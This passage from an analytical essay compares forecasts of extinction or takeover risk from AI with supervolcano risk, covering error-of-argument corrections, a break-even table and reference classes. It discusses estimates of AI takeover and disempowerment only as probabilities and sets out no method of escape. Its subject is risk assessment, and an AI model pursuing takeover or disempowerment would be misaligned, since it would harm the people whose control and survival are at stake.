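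A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends such forecasts in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress accurately and can be used alongside scenarios. Both points are true, but a forecaster's accuracy about AI progress is weak evidence that their extinction forecasts are accurate.

Price also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about who bears the burden of proof. Price thinks that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously, so the burden falls on those who dismiss the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict AI. A reader objected that if the probabilities are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restrictions would increase the risk. The burden of proof matters for deciding what governments should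 do, but it doesn't help decide which risk is larger, because neither should be presumed larger at the outset.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A single number doesn't show how uncertain an estimate is. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to show the whole range of possible risks, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

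Ranges can even give "which is larger?" two answers. Suppose a person thinks there is a 70% chance that AI takeover is practically impossible and a 30% chance that the risk is 5% this century. Their overall estimate is:

*(70% × 0) + (30% × 5%) = 1.5%*

The 1.5% figure is 150 times Ord's estimate for super-eruptions. The same person also thinks volcanoes are probably the greater danger, because AI poses no danger in the first case, and the two views are consistent. The 1.5% matters more for deciding how much to spend on prevention now, because nobody knows which case is real. Finding out would be valuable because the two cases differ so much. If research could establish that takeover was impossible, people could stop worrying about it, whereas no discovery is likely to change the estimated eruption rate by nearly as much.

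### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Very small probabilities have a further problem. A calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as:

*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is the chance if it isn't.

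Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so the reader's overall estimate is about one in a million and the report's figure hardly affects it.

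A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Errors can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age, at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction. NASA lost a Mars probe because two pieces of software used different units.

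Particle colliders are the most extreme example. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. A safety analysis for an earlier collider put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance that the analysis was wrong. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument after the collider had been running for five years.

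Grilo's estimate of the risk of extinction from a volcano, 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year, has the same weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that his method is wrong, in which case the risk is 6 in a billion per year, the result of the more cautious inputs. The total is:

*(0.9 × 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴) + (0.1 × 6 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year*

That is about 18,000 times his figure. It would barely change if his figure were ten times higher or lower, because almost all the estimated risk now comes from a judgement about how the calculation might fail.

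Humanity's survival of earlier eruptions is independent evidence that the extinction risk is at most about 0.1% per century, even if the climate models are wrong. If Grilo's method has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is 0.1%, the total is about 0.01% per century. This happens to equal Ord's estimate, which also covers permanent collapse.

The correction barely changes moderately high estimates. If someone puts the risk from AI at 10%, a small chance of a mistake might make it 10.001%. But the correction raises very low estimates, such as Fodor's 0.0005%. A person who accepted his reasoning but saw a 5% chance that it was flawed, and put the risk at 1% if so, would arrive at about 0.05%, a hundred times his figure. It also lowers near-certain estimates. If Yampolskiy's argument for 99.9% had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 5%, the total would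 fall to about 90%.

This method can also be misused. titotal imagines a man who knows little about supervolcanoes and, wanting to be humble, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a caldera-forming eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high. Some of the AI researchers who answered 5% may have made the same mistake. If a reassuring argument might be flawed, that justifies raising an estimate only as far as the danger would be plausible without the argument.

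### A break-even test

Because these numbers are so uncertain, the table below shows how wrong they would have to be to change the ranking. It compares estimates for AI with the 0.1% cap on the volcanic extinction risk and with Ord's 0.01%. The last column gives the share of super-eruptions that would have to cause the same outcome for the two risks to be equal. That share assumes one super-eruption every 15,000 years, which gives a 0.67% chance in a century and about 0.52% between 2022 and 2100.

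| Estimate for AI | Outcome and period | Risk | Above 0.1%? | Above 0.01%? | Share of super-eruptions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe, 100 years | 10% | Yes | Yes | Over 100% |
| Published AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment, 100 years | 5% | Yes | Yes | Over 100% |
| Tournament AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Yes | Yes | Over 100% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Yes | Yes | 73% |
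| Best-scoring AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 0.24% | Yes | Yes | 46% |
| Sceptics | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | Barely | Yes | 23% |
| Best-scoring superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.088% | No | Yes | 17% |
| Fodor | Extinction by 2120 | 0.0005% | No | No | 0.08% |

The first three estimates are higher than the chance that a super-eruption will happen at all. Anyone who accepts one of them should rank AI higher even if every super-eruption would end humanity.

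The lower estimates are harder to compare with the 0.1% cap because they cover different periods and outcomes. The cap covers a century, while most of the forecasts stop at 2100. Over the shorter period, the cap falls to between 0.07% and 0.08%, slightly below the best-scoring superforecasters' 0.088%. The cap also covers only extinction, whereas the sceptics' 0.12% covers every form of existential catastrophe. For supervolcanic risk to reach 0.12%, about one super-eruption in four would have to cause extinction or permanent collapse, but Ord's figures imply one in seventy.

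The test is also biased towards finding volcanoes the larger risk, because it compares a best guess for AI with an upper limit for eruptions. In a paper on collider safety, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) explains that a bound obtained from the absence of past disasters doesn't show how far below it the actual risk lies, which could be zero. An AI estimate below the limit therefore doesn't show that AI is the smaller risk, but an estimate above it is good evidence that AI is the larger one, provided the estimate is roughly right.

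The researchers' 5% estimate would have to be 50 times too high for the actual risk to equal the cap, and 500 times too high for it to equal Ord's volcanic figure. Errors of that size are possible, given how much the wording of a question can change the answers. The superforecasters probably made smaller errors because they were used to small probabilities.

### Reference classes for AI

Another way to make the AI figure less subjective is to check how often a reference class, a group of past events that resemble the arrival of advanced AI, ended badly. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes and calculated the probability of human extinction within fifty years that each would imply.

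| Reference class | Lowest and highest result | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Other species when a more capable one appears | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | Nearly 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
| Harm from existing AI systems | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

Different ways of combining the classes give a risk of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The results for takeover are higher, with AI controlling between 5% and 60% of the resources people now have. Freitas-Groff expects the existential risk, which includes disempowerment, to lie between the extinction and takeover results. Most of the classes don't support the view that extinction is more likely than not.

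The estimated risk depends heavily on which species one counts. About half of all large animal species died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% risk if humans are the only relevant case. But the seven other living great ape species are also intelligent and caused no known extinctions, so averaging over all eight gives 6%. Averaging over 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

The result for inventions has a similar problem. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the estimate comes from a formula for events that have never happened. With the starting assumption Freitas-Groff uses, the chance after *n* harmless cases is:

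*0.5 ÷ (n + 1)*

A list of seven threatening inventions gives 6.3%, and a list of 81 gives 0.6%. The figure therefore depends on how many inventions someone counts as threatening, not on any disaster they caused.

Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps offering the comparison that suits it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that none of these reference classes is relevant to whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure.

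Ord's estimate for super-eruptions is equivalent to 0.005% over fifty years, almost exactly the average for other alleged extinction threats. Someone who sees AI as one more such threat could therefore reasonably consider the two risks equal. On the averages for every other class, AI is the larger risk. The main objection to grouping AI with these threats is that most of them, such as asteroids and exploding stars, do not pursue goals or respond to what people do.

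### Natural risk as a standard for acceptable risk

Some people also compare AI with volcanoes to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. Kent calls this the argument of dominant risk. In one version, a new man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks that people can't avoid. People involved in collider policy discussed an "asteroid test", which would allow a man-made extinction risk below about one in a billion per year.

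A volcanic version of the test would have a limit a thousand times higher than the asteroid test, because Ord's estimate for super-eruptions is about one in a million per year. Fodor's estimate for AI, about one in 20 million per year, would pass the volcanic test but exceed the asteroid limit by a factor of 50. All the other estimates in the break-even table would fail both tests.

Kent rejects this way of reasoning, though he accepts that many thoughtful people find it persuasive. He argues that a natural danger people must live with doesn't justify imposing another on them. Nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year on the grounds that many more die naturally.

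He derives a far stricter limit from British rules on radioactive waste, which allow no more than a one in a million chance per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. If a risk to everyone should be no worse in expected deaths, then with a world population of six billion:

*acceptable risk per year = 10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵*

Counting the people who would otherwise live in the future lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² per year. Price suggests a looser limit based on commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. He offers it only as a crude upper bound.

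Kent's figures leave out benefits, and he concedes that it is partly fair to object to this. The objection is stronger for AI than for colliders, because safe AI might cure diseases and reduce other existential risks. A developer could also never prove that an AI system met Kent's limit, because, as Ord and colleagues showed, the chance of a mistake in any safety argument would be vastly greater than 10⁻¹⁵.

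Kent's criticism of natural risk as a standard doesn't depend on those figures. He points out that the asteroid threat is avoidable, since people could learn to deflect asteroids, and much of the danger from a super-eruption is avoidable too. If governments stored enough food to halve the volcanic risk, the volcanic test would require AI developers to halve the risk from AI, even though nothing about AI had changed.
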